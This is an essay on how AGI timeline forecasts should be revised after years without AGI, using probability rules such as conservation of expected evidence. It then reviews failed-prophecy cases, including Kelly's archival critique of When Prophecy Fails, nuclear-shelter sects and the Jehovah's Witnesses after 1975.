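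The table shows what two empty years do to all four of these invented forecasts.

| Forecast at the start of 2026 | Median | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Chance of AGI in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in each of ten years | End of 2030, then end of 2031 | 50%, then 37.5% | 10%, then 12.5% |
| 8% in each of ten years, 20% later or never | Early 2032, then early 2033 | 40%, then 29% | 8%, then 9.5% |
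| 13% every year if AGI has not yet arrived | End of 2030, then end of 2032 | 50%, then 34% | 13%, then 13% |
| Evenly divided between short and long views | Mid-2030, then end of 2036 | 55%, then 42% | 11%, then 14% |

A prophecy held with certainty, such as Miller's, is refuted when the predicted day passes without the event. It can't be rescaled, because it left no probability for later days and the rule would require dividing by zero. Miller's followers needed a new chronology to get a new date, whereas the forecaster in the first example had already assigned 10% to 2031 before 2026 began.

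### The empty years since 1956

AI researchers have been trying to build AGI for about seventy years without success, and a sceptic may think this is reason enough to doubt forecasts of its arrival. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy examines this argument by imagining someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much labour and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. It works out what chance this person should give AGI by various dates.

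Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the answer depends heavily on the chance one gave AGI in the first year of trying, and on when one starts counting. In a simple version of the calculation, if the first-year chance was p, then after n empty years the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is one half. If p was 10% and the count starts in 1956, seventy years without AGI reduce the chance of it arriving in 2026 to 1.3%. If the count starts in 2012, on the argument that nobody had a promising method before then, the chance is 4.2%. With a p of 1%, the two starting dates give 0.6% and 0.9%. The seventy years are therefore strong evidence only against people who expected early success. The calculation also leaves out how capable AI has become, which most forecasters would now consider far more informative than the number of years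 that have passed.

### Why the chance of a fixed claim should not drift

"AGI by the end of 2030" is a fixed claim, since its wording and its deadline stay the same while the evidence changes. Before 2026, the forecaster in the first example could work out what the next two years might do to it. There was a 20% chance that AGI would arrive, which would take the claim to 100%, and an 80% chance that it would not, which would take the claim to 37.5%. The average is

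20% × 100% + 80% × 37.5% = 50%

which is the probability the forecaster started with. This is true of any consistent forecaster. Yudkowsky named the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, where he writes it as

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

H is the claim, and E is evidence that may or may not turn up. If the forecaster had expected to end up at 40% on average, they should have started at 40%.

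The principle concerns the average, so the direction of the next change can still be predictable. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) corrects the common misreading that it can't be. When an event could happen at any time before a deadline, its probability will usually fall slightly as the deadline approaches and occasionally jump. In the example, it falls in four cases out of five. Anyone who looks at AGI forecasts before AGI exists sees only cases in which the jump has not happened, so honest forecasts should show a slow decline unless other news has been encouraging.

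Each year without AGI removes the earliest dates from the forecast, so the median moves later unless good news offsets the loss. A median that stays put is therefore a sign of growing optimism. To keep the end of 2030 as the median after two such years, the forecaster would have to raise the chance of AGI by that date from 37.5% back to 50%, and should be able to explain why.

The same principle limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should see more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for a claim will ever rise to x times its current value. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 2% chance should therefore see at most a 5% chance that their estimate will ever reach 40%.

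Carlsmith found a related inconsistency in his own numbers. He had once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of advanced, agentic AI by then at 65%, which implied that he would be about 92% sure of safety if such systems appeared. He realized he would be much more frightened than that, and decided that his 5% had been too low.

### Four tests for a real record

These results suggest four things to check when a forecaster has moved a date.

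After a year without AGI or encouraging news, the estimated chance of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2030, should fall. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by 2033 because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. By contrast, a forecaster who moves from "almost certainly by 2027" to "almost certainly by 2029" has only postponed the predicted date.

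**Do revisions go both ways?** Each year without AGI pushes every forecast's median later, so a run of later dates proves little. Moves to earlier dates are more informative, because the passage of time alone never causes them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 to earlier ones. Disappointing evidence has to count as well as encouraging evidence. Yudkowsky recalls the priest Friedrich Spee, who complained in 1631 that witch-hunters took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. A forecaster who thinks AGI is closer after every impressive model, and also after every disappointing one, makes the same mistake.

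One-way revision is also common among economic and energy forecasters. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. If forecasters use all the information they have, one revision should not help to predict the next. In fifty of his fifty-one tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, which suggests that the forecasters were absorbing news too slowly.

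**Does the milestone stay the same?** *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) compares forecasts from people who have given more than one date, and warns that even the same person often changes their definition of AGI between forecasts. If someone's first date was for AI that can do almost all remote work and their next is for AI that can do the work of programmers, the second date may be earlier only because the milestone is easier to reach.

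A missed date should shift some confidence to the rival view, but the shift can be small at first. A forecaster who gave the short view 90% instead of 50% should still be at 85% after two years without the predicted event, so a small loss of confidence doesn't prove stubbornness. After four such years, the figure should be 66%. If it is still 90% or higher, the forecaster needs other evidence to justify it. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a similar test to measure how entrenched language models' beliefs are. It checks whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will change.

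### What the tests cannot settle

A single forecaster supplies very little data. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure how much one person's probability for a claim moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares. If the claim starts at probability p and is eventually settled, a rational person's total should average p(1 − p), or 0.25 for a claim that starts at 50%. A total above 5 would be strong evidence of irrationality, but to reach it someone would have to swing between 25% and 75% twenty times.

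Augenblick and Rabin show that no single record of very small changes can prove someone irrational. This is a problem for the critics, who complain that believers in near-term AGI change their minds too little. Records that contain only dates are even less useful, because for any series of expected values, there is some situation in which a rational person would quite probably produce it.

More data would help. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pools forecasts of several events when there are only a few for each. Forecasts of smaller milestones on the way to AGI could be pooled in a similar way. Pooling many forecasters helps less than one might expect, because they read the same news and one another's work, and so tend to make the same errors.

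Overconfident forecasters can also look good in small samples. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the right probability is 90%. Someone who says 99% on all of them will seem wiser than the crowd nine times out of ten, but will lose more on the one miss than they gain on the nine successes.

None of the four tests works with a vague milestone, because nobody can tell whether it was reached in a given year. Sceptics can cause this problem as easily as believers. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that no score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, not even 100%, would show that a system is AGI. That is a reasonable view of a test designed as a low bar, and the essay accepts high scores as a sign of progress. But a sceptic who rejects one test still has to name another that a machine could pass, or the prediction can never be proved wrong.

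## The 1954 flood prophecy and what the archives show

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, did most to popularize the idea that believers cling harder to a prophecy after it fails. The three had secretly joined a small group near Chicago that expected a flood on 21 December 1954. By their account, when no flood came, the leading members kept their faith and began to recruit as they never had before.

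Kelly compared the book with UFO magazines of the time and with the researchers' notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. He concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it. The documents support much, but not all, of this.

### The theory they set out to test

The blog post *A man with a conviction is a hard man to change* (2016) takes its title from the book's first sentence and reproduces the opening passage. In that passage, the convinced man turns away from anyone who disagrees and questions the source of any facts or figures he is shown. Festinger and his colleagues proposed that undeniable evidence against a belief can even leave the believer more convinced than before.

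Their explanation became known as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or of acting against a belief, which people supposedly reduce by changing what they think. Someone who has given up a job because the world is about to end feels this discomfort when the world does not end. Dropping the belief would mean admitting that the sacrifice was pointless. Keeping it is also uncomfortable, because the date has plainly passed. Persuading other people offers a way out, since a belief seems more likely to be true if many people share it. The authors therefore expected more recruiting after a failed prophecy, but only under five conditions:

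1. The believer is deeply convinced, and the belief affects what he or she does.
2. The believer has taken an important step because of it that is difficult to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it clearly.
4. Events do refute it, and the believer recognizes this.
5. The believer has the support of other believers.

*When Prophecy Fails* suggests that a lone believer would probably give in to the evidence, but that members of a group could help one another resist it. Its third condition, that events must be able to clearly refute the belief, excludes a forecaster who gives AGI only an even chance of arriving by 2030.

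*When Prophecy Fails* takes its first examples from history, including the early Christians after the crucifixion, the Millerites, and the Sabbateans, a Jewish movement whose messiah converted to Islam. Melton found errors in this part of the book. For example, it says the Millerite movement had "virtually disappeared" by the spring of 1845, but several million people still belong to churches that grew out of it.

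### The book's account of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that extraterrestrials, including one who claimed to be Jesus, sent her messages through automatic writing, in which a spirit supposedly guides the writer's hand. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, who ran a discussion group on UFOs and the occult in East Lansing. The university dismissed Charles that December for promoting his beliefs too aggressively.

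The researchers learned of Martin from a newspaper story. They and several paid observers joined her followers in both towns, posing as believers, and slipped away to a bathroom, the porch or a hotel room to write up their notes.

According to the book, which calls Martin "Marian Keech", the group avoided publicity before the flood date and turned most reporters away. On 17 December a caller, probably a prankster, who gave his name as Captain Video told Martin that a saucer would land in her garden at four that afternoon. When none came, the members decided that it had been a practice session. On the night of 20 December they cut the metal out of their clothes, rehearsed a password ("I left my hat at home") and waited for a visitor at midnight. When no one came, someone pointed to a second clock that was a few minutes slow. That clock also reached midnight without a visitor, and the members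 sat in stunned silence.

At about a quarter to five in the morning, Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The members telephoned the newspapers to share this "Christmas message". On Christmas Eve they sang carols outside the house and waited for spacemen in front of some 200 unruly spectators. Martin soon left the area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital. The book claims that her faith and the Laugheads' remained "firm, unshaken and lasting".

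### Recruiting before the flood date

The claim that the failed prophecy led the group to recruit more depends on the group having recruited little beforehand. Festinger later wrote that it had made only a "brief spurt" of effort to recruit in August and September 1954, before it turned to secrecy. But Kelly found evidence of recruiting from the spring onwards.

In April and May, Martin wrote down several messages in which aliens told her to seek followers, including one to "spread the news, tell the story". Laughead published a similar message, almost certainly hers, in the May issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. In August he wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers about the flood. According to the book, none of them printed the letter, but Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, followed by a second letter in October. The first letter also announced a forthcoming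 book of Martin's teachings. The researchers' notes record that Martin thought her job until the cataclysm was to "gather in the recruits", though her own word was closer to "initiates".

Some of Kelly's most vivid evidence, from the last days before the flood date, is harder to interpret. On 18 December Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing", and the next day the researchers thought Martin was starting to organize it by handing callers over to lieutenants. But the saucer expected on 17 December had already failed to appear. If that counts as the first disconfirmation, the theory would predict a burst of recruiting on the 18th.

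Kelly objects that *When Prophecy Fails* shifts the start of the group's increased recruiting to suit its theory, and he gives a good example. In early December, a salesman of cemetery plots came to the door, and Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book treats this as part of a period of little recruiting. When Martin spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, the book presents it as a sign of new zeal. A simpler explanation for that day's activity, found in Riecken's notes, is that newspaper stories were bringing people to the house.

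The documents show that the group sought followers before any predicted saucer failed to arrive, and that the researchers knew about much of this recruiting. They can't show whether recruiting rose afterwards, because nobody counted the letters and conversations in either period. The group's attitude to reporters did change. Kelly suggests that the members had been too busy preparing for their journey to talk to a hostile press, and later wanted to answer its mockery. This is plausible, but it is his interpretation. Better evidence comes from Marsh Ray, an observer who first visited on Christmas Day. He saw people waiting for a sign but no recruiting, so if the failure did set off a campaign, it was short.

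### Brother Henry

Before these notes became available, a reader could reasonably believe that the observers had little effect. The book does acknowledge some influence. One evening in November, Martin more or less demanded that one of the researchers lead the meeting. The researcher suggested silent meditation, during which a member acted as a medium for the first time. *The Case of the Invisible Experimenter(s)*, a column by the president of the Association for Psychological Science, retells this incident but calls the observers "likely a minor factor" in the later surge of recruiting. It also calls the book's discussion of the problem "a model of good science".

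The notes describe a much larger role for Riecken. At a November meeting, Martin's followers sat meditating until he arrived. Martin introduced him as "Brother Henry", a title she had given nobody else, and asked whether he had a message for them. Riecken wrote in early December that he "could have taken over the movement" if he had brought a message. He told a member that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods, which deeply impressed her. Shortly before the flood date, Martin gave him a message that named him the favourite son of God. Kelly used ChatGPT to read its faded handwriting. The evidence for Riecken's standing does not depend on that reading, because he and another observer both described it in their notes.

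Riecken's behaviour on the night of 20 December matters most. After midnight, he pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed. When Martin produced a message explaining what had happened, Riecken mocked it as "pretty dense". He then walked out, and Laughead followed. Martin, still inside, wept and warned of dark forces that were trying to break up the group. Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked him for help. Laughead replied with a long speech in which he said "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt".

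Riecken took the speech as confirmation of the theory. It does fit the idea that sacrifice makes a belief hard to give up, but Laughead was also comforting Riecken, who had just begged him for reassurance. Riecken went back inside, thanked Laughead in front of the others and announced that all his doubts had gone. Festinger wrote that when Martin heard this, she "brightened up fantastically and her eyes were shining and she started writing" the Christmas message.

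The notes establish this order of events. Kelly infers that Riecken drove both the speech and the message. Kelly is clearly right about the speech, which answered a direct plea. The message is less certain, because Martin might have written something similar if Riecken had not been there. She had already written one explanation that night without his encouragement, and the group had found an excuse for the missing saucer three days earlier. Kelly also writes in his summary that Riecken "later admitted he had 'precipitated' the climactic events of the study". In the notes, which date from that night, Riecken used "precipitated" for a smaller event, "quite a scene inside of the house" after he walked out.

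Afterwards Riecken told the members that he was the "earthly verifier", who would check their accounts against what the space brothers already knew, and he used this role to interview them. The role also gave him access to a box of Martin's sealed prophecies, which he closed with a magical seal and gave to another observer, Don Salzman. In the book, a believer called "Mark" has the box and refuses to break the seal even to get his own papers out, and the book presents his refusal as evidence of lasting faith. Kelly calls the incident "apparently fabricated". If the notes describe the same box over the same period, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

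Other observers also strengthened the belief they had come to study. Elizabeth Williams introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of Williams and another observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials. When a family service agency asked a psychologist to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told the psychologist that she was a researcher and that the investigation had to stop. University officials then had the psychologist drop the case. A writer for Discover had already called the investigators the "least savory thing about this group," based only on the published book.

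### Whether Martin recanted

Kelly says that Martin recanted. In 1955 Martin told Gray Barker, editor of the UFO magazine *The Saucerian*, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead told Barker that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

Neither of them quite admitted a mistake. Martin denied having expected what she had told her followers to expect, though she had sent them into the garden several times in one night to meet the saucers. Laughead's remark is a clear reinterpretation of the kind Melton calls spiritualization. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a report on Kelly's study, also describes the reality as "more nuanced than a simple admission of error".

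But Martin did abandon the prophecy over the next few years. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She took the name Sister Thedra and taught for decades. Her followers collected her teachings in twenty-four volumes, and Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prediction or the Christmas message in any of them. Her later students would probably have accepted both, so her silence is good evidence that she did not want to revive them.

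Thirty years after the flood failed to come, she was still predicting disaster. Melton's 1985 article opens with a recent message from "Mrs. Keech" warning that "fires shall rage" and that floods would sweep people away. The passage he quotes gives no date for the floods.

### Why the group broke up

Both the book and the archives show that the group broke up within weeks. According to the book, outside pressure scattered people who still believed. The group was certainly under great pressure. On 27 December Martin's husband ordered everyone out of the house because the police were coming. Martin hid in the suburb of Winnetka, while a Michigan court considered whether Laughead was insane and took custody of his youngest daughter.

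Kelly thinks the belief itself died, though it clearly survived for a few days. In Winnetka, Martin insisted that aliens had been hiding among the spectators on Christmas Eve. But a young follower there admitted to feeling let down, and Martin asked anxiously whether Laughead was "selling out". Several members gave Martin money for living expenses, though Ray said it was not for the cause. One of them, whom the book calls Edna, said in January that she was still writing to Martin to ask for messages. Most of the other members remain unidentified, so nobody knows what they believed a year later. Kelly thinks none of them kept the faith, largely because there is no sign that they did.

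The cause of the break-up is also unclear. The group faced disappointment, the police, the court and ridicule within the same fortnight. Small UFO groups of the 1950s often broke up within months anyway, usually because of quarrels.

The Laugheads, who never formally recanted, are the most difficult case. They stayed in contact with Martin and later studied alien messages with her in Latin America. In May 1955 they waited for another saucer on the word of a rival medium. Kelly does not count this as persistence, because by the standard in *When Prophecy Fails* only belief in Martin's prophecy or the Christmas message would qualify. Festinger and his coauthors did not expect disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity, so Kelly sees no reason to expect disappointed followers of Martin to give up UFOs.

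Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs "deepened despite the failure". He and Kelly largely agree on the facts but differ on which belief the failed prophecy tested. Melton argued that a prediction is usually only one support for a religious group's much larger set of beliefs and relationships, and that a failed prediction would logically be fatal to a group with nothing else to hold it together. Martin and the Laugheads had believed in alien messages before they met, and they still did after the date passed. Many of the people who gathered in Oak Park that December had come for the rescue and had little reason to stay when it didn't happen.

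### Festinger's two versions

One of the problems Kelly identifies was visible in Festinger's published books, without any archive. He described the group again in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, published only a year after the first book, and the two descriptions are very different.

| | *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) | *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of belief | Of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, 8 were heavily committed, 7 were somewhat doubtful and 18 could "hardly be called members" | A group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages |
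| Doubt before the flood date | Several people drifted away, including a woman who went for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back | Scepticism was "quite rare" and confined to people who had not joined by choice, such as a leader's teenage daughter |
| After the failure | Committed members who were together kept their faith, while others lost theirs | Outwardly, the members' faith "did not seem to waver at all" |

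Kelly concludes that Festinger must have misrepresented the group in at least one of the books. In the first, many of those involved were never firm believers and some left early, while the second describes a united group whose faith survived. Careless summarizing could explain some of the differences, since condensing a book into a few pages means leaving out minor characters, but the omissions all help the theory.

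In a later essay about Schachter, Festinger recalled that people in the group had begun to see Riecken "almost as a minor leader". He admitted more there than in the 1956 book, but still much less than the notes show.

### Replies to Kelly

The dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend cognitive dissonance theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column on the site QOSHE, in response to a *New Yorker* article that asked whether cognitive dissonance is real. They point out that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow after disconfirmation or that the growth would last forever, and that thousands of later experiments have tested the theory in other ways.

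This is a fair defence of the theory, which does not depend on Martin's case, but it does not support the book's claims of lasting faith and a dramatic rise in recruiting. The five conditions also make the theory hard to test on a case like this, because when a group breaks up, its members lose one another's support, and a defender can always say that the fifth condition no longer held.

Defenders of religion have welcomed Kelly's findings, because some New Testament scholars had used the book to explain why the first Christians preached so energetically after the death of Jesus. Lyman (2025) complains in *The Spectator* that academics used it "to bludgeon religion". *When the Book About When Prophecy Fails Fails*, in Christian Scholar's Review, adds that Martin's followers, unlike the apostles, did not travel the world and die for what they believed. The contrast is real, but one UFO group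 is too little evidence to confirm or refute an explanation of the rise of Christianity, even now that we know the group dissolved.

In a discussion of Kelly on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the three psychologists fit their own theory, because they had made a bold prediction, campaigned for it harder than ever when events went against it, and won over most of their profession. Another reader thought the cases were very different, because Martin's followers only had to look out of the window to see that they were wrong, while a claim about group psychology takes a lot of research to check. This reader added that the psychologists also had careers to advance, and that if they knew their findings were false when they published them, they had privately changed their minds, which would make this fraud rather than dissonance.

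Which reader is right depends on what the authors believed in 1956. Kelly says that their notes "leave no option but to conclude the misrepresentations were intentional", but he writes that "history is silent" on whether any of the three still believed in the theory by then. Both statements could be true, because researchers who are sure of a theory may leave out inconvenient facts that they think are misleading. The notes prove that the authors knew of recruiting and interference that they played down, but not that they thought their main conclusion was false.

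### What one group could have shown

If *When Prophecy Fails* had been accurate in every detail, it would have shown that a group can respond to a failed prophecy by recruiting harder. That would be worth knowing, because many people would have expected the group to disband. The researchers had also stated their prediction before the event, which would make its success more impressive than an explanation found afterwards.

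A study of one group could not have shown how often groups double down after a failed prophecy. If only one group in twenty did, researchers who studied a single group would still have a 5% chance of choosing one that did. Under Laplace's rule of succession, observing one group that doubled down gives a 67% estimate that the next group will, and observing one that didn't gives 33%. Kelly's correction therefore removes the best-known example of doubling down without showing that groups usually dissolve. The eight committed members in the house are much closer to one observation than to eight, because they sat in the same room, heard the same messages and watched one another's reactions.

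Even that one observation is hard to use, because the observers made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief. According to the theory, believers need social support to survive a disconfirmation, and the researchers were supplying some of it. Some of their influence also worked against belief, since Riecken spent part of the night demanding that people admit the failure, and other observers' quiet neutrality may have dampened enthusiasm. Sielaff's (2009) slides on the case, *When Prophecy Fails*, quote the religion scholar Mathew Schmalz's conclusion that "there is no way of knowing what would have happened without them".

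Schmalz's point also limits what anyone can conclude from the break-up. Kelly points out that the group collapsed despite all the researchers' influence, but a group that relied on Brother Henry for guidance might have collapsed partly because he went back to Minneapolis. To find out how such groups behave when left alone, researchers would have to choose many of them and measure their belief and recruiting before the predicted dates, then track both the members who left and those who stayed.

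## What happened to other religious movements after failed prophecies

*When Prophecy Fails* inspired other researchers to look for groups that had predicted a date for a prophesied event. In the main case studies since then, ordinary members did not recruit harder after the date passed, and in some groups they almost stopped recruiting. Scholars still disagree about whether such groups usually survive, which is a separate question because a group can outlive its prophecy without any member becoming more convinced.

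### Two groups that took shelter from nuclear war

In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published an attempt to replicate Festinger's findings. They studied a Pentecostal group they called the Church of the True Word, whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", seemed to foretell an imminent nuclear war. Melton recounts that members expected the war to kill a third of humanity and to leave the group with miraculous powers of healing. On 4 July about 135 of them entered fallout shelters, and 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to come out.

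A few hours later she asked them in church, "Did you have victory?" and they answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an immediate attack. They concluded that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world. In interviews they said they believed as firmly as before, and they still thought war was close. But they did not try to win converts, although the press was watching them and they had plenty of opportunities.

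Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, watched a similar failure as it happened. They studied a small sect in Missoula, Montana, called the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, which the mainstream Baha'i Faith disowns. Its leader, the chiropractor Leland Jensen, came to believe he was the return of Jesus while in prison for molesting a 15-year-old patient. He predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980, and about 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. With Jensen's permission, the researchers joined the group's activities about a month before that date. They spent the day in three of the shelters and interviewed 41 of his followers over the next six months.

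The group met all five of Festinger's conditions. Members had run up large bills building shelters, some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and he had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. Members were also committed recruiters, so the researchers could see whether they recruited more or less after the prophecy failed.

When 5:55 passed, nobody in the community shelter mentioned it. Some people slipped out through the unfinished door, and later a large group went to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Jensen moved the predicted date of the war to 7 May, and then to 22 or 23 May. Most members did not believe the 7 May prediction, and as far as the researchers could tell, nobody believed the last one. Jensen later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws". On 16 May he brought a box of his books to a meeting and urged his followers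 to "Teach as you never have before!", but nobody took a book. Attendance at the group's regular feasts fell from about 80 on the eve of the predicted war to 36 in May and 11 in September.

These figures exaggerate the loss of faith. Some of the 80 were friends and relatives who had never believed, and some believers stayed away because they were exhausted or tired of the quarrelling. Six months after the date, the researchers could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen himself. Outside Montana almost everyone had stopped, including the whole Arkansas group, though that finding is based on only eight interviews.

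Balch and colleagues found that some members of the group they studied, who had seemed to be true believers in April, insisted in May that they had always been sceptical. Because of discrepancies like this, they are not entirely convinced by Hardyck and Braden, who did not observe the True Word group directly and relied on what members told them afterwards. Hardyck and Braden's finding that nobody recruited is fairly safe, since outsiders could have seen recruiting, but their finding that faith stayed firm is less certain.

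### Leaders, reporters and fellow believers

Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons why the group they studied did not recruit. The public had not mocked the group much, so members had little need to justify themselves. Members also supported one another so much that they didn't need converts to reassure them. Festinger had thought that believers needed some support to withstand a failed prophecy, but he had not considered that a lot of support might remove the urge to recruit.

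Both suggestions also fit Jensen's group, so they do not explain why his followers were so demoralized when Mrs. Shepard's claimed a victory. Balch and colleagues think the difference came from what happened in the first hours and days. Mrs. Shepard's shelters had an intercom, so the leaders could answer doubts as soon as anyone raised them. Jensen's followers were scattered, many of them at home, and he had made no plan for keeping in touch. He offered explanations piecemeal, and the Missoula group did not meet for seventeen days. Mrs. Shepard's followers also faced reporters together when they left the shelters. Balch and colleagues suspect that having to act as believers in front of sceptics renews people's commitment.

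They drew the same contrast with Dorothy Martin's group, relying on *When Prophecy Fails* for its account of her quick new message and her followers' eagerness to talk to reporters. Kelly's archival findings make this comparison much less useful, because one of the researchers helped to prompt the message and the group soon broke up. Without it, there are only two groups to compare, and they differed in many ways. Mrs. Shepard's followers may have stayed together because she responded promptly, or because they had spent six weeks underground together.

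### Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

There are much better data on the Jehovah's Witnesses, because in the 1970s their active members reported each month how many hours they had preached. They descend from the Bible Students, followers of the American preacher Charles Taze Russell. *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997) lists 1914, 1918, 1920, 1925 and 1940 as dates that Russell and his successor set.

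The Bible Students had hoped to go to heaven in 1914. When they did not, their organization, the Watch Tower Society, kept the date and came to teach that Christ's kingdom had begun invisibly in heaven that year. The outbreak of the First World War in the same year made this easier to believe. The Society also admitted part of the error. Its history *Testing and Sifting From Within* quotes a 1916 article on the expected ascent to heaven: "We merely inferred it and, evidently, erred." One believer wrote to a friend who had left, "Probably I look ridiculous to you because I did not go to Heaven", but he still defended Russell, who had pointed to 1914 for forty years. After another disappointment in 1925, attendance fell sharply in some French and Swiss congregations. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt studied the Witnesses' history in 1970 and found, in Kelly's summary, that failed predictions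 reduced their recruiting.

The excitement about 1975 began in 1966, when the Society published a chronology by which 6,000 years of human history would end in autumn 1975. It never officially predicted that the world would end that year, but its magazines and speakers came close. *1975*, a page on JWfacts, a website critical of the Witnesses, collects their statements. In 1974 the Society's newsletter praised members for selling their homes to spend the "short time remaining" as full-time preachers. In 1980 the Society conceded that some statements had made fulfilment by 1975 seem "more of a probability than a mere possibility".

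The table uses the Society's yearly totals, which JWfacts reproduces in *Watchtower statistics from 1968*. Each reporting year begins the previous September, so the 1976 reporting year began in September 1975, just as the 6,000 years ended.

| Year | Average active members | Hours of preaching | Hours per member | Baptisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1,656,673 | 300 million | 181 | 193,990 |
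| 1974 | 1,880,713 | 371 million | 197 | 297,872 |
| 1975 | 2,062,449 | 382 million | 185 | 295,073 |
| 1976 | 2,138,537 | 342 million | 160 | 182,587 |
| 1977 | 2,117,194 | 302 million | 143 | 114,786 |
| 1978 | 2,086,698 | 290 million | 139 | 88,361 |
| 1979 | 2,097,070 | 300 million | 143 | 106,102 |

The average membership of the Jehovah's Witnesses in 1978 was only 2.4% below its 1976 peak. But between 1975 and 1978, their hours of preaching fell by 24% and baptisms fell by 70%. They preached for about 1,300 hours per baptism in 1975 and about 3,300 in 1978, so outsiders seem to have lost interest even faster than members lost zeal.

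There was no mass departure worldwide. Subtracting each year's growth from its baptisms shows roughly how many people died, left or stopped preaching, though some people start preaching before their baptism. The result is between 5% and 6.5% of the previous year's membership in every year from 1975 to 1978, with no clear rise after the date. Watchtower's statement that "the number who defected was relatively small" is therefore believable worldwide, but some countries did much worse. In Korea, where the Society suspected that some teachers had been "very strong on the 1975 date", active membership fell by 26% in just over three years.

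The Dutch Witnesses followed the same pattern. Singelenberg (1989), in *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that their missionary work increased significantly before 1975 and declined by a similar amount afterwards. He doubts that the case properly tests Festinger's theory, because the Society had worded the prophecy so ambiguously. He also suggests that dissonance may have affected the Witnesses more before the date than after it. The Witnesses preached less after 1975 even though an ambiguous prophecy is easier to explain away.

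The Jehovah's Witnesses eventually recovered. Membership grew by 49% between 1970 and 1975, by 5% in the next five years and by 33% in the five after that. Stark and Iannaccone explain that by the 1990s most members had been very young in 1975 or had joined later. Much of the recovery therefore came from people who had never experienced the disappointment. The leaders also became more careful. In 1995 they reinterpreted a teaching about the world's last "generation" so that it no longer limited how long the end might take.

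### The case that groups usually survive

Melton argues that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because members have other beliefs and friendships to fall back on. He says they reinterpret the predicted event as an invisible, spiritual one, which he calls spiritualization. They also repair ties within the group by praying, singing and encouraging one another, which he calls reaffirmation.

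The Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups in Europe and America, is his main example of spiritualization. An Englishman named Richard Grave said that a Christlike visitor had promised to reveal himself through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Members expected a spectacular event that everyone would see. When nothing happened, one of them, Nellie Cain, wrote that people should have looked for the inner meaning of the words. A year later she reported that cosmic energies had been pouring out ever since. Members did not noticeably increase their recruiting.

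In 1814, the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced at the age of 64 that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh, and several doctors confirmed that she was pregnant. Her symptoms disappeared without a birth, and she died within weeks. Her follower George Turner said that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of the believers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when that prediction failed too. John Wroe replaced him as the leading figure by teaching that the child would return after a period of testing with no fixed end.

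The Millerites also found it easier to believe in an invisible event than in a new date. After October 1844, each further date attracted fewer believers than the last. Those who accepted Hiram Edson's idea of an unseen event in heaven became the Seventh-day Adventists. Edson had the idea while he was supporting fellow believers, not trying to convert the public. At dawn on 23 October, some of the people who had waited in his barn went home. He prayed with the rest, and then they set out to comfort other Adventists in the area.

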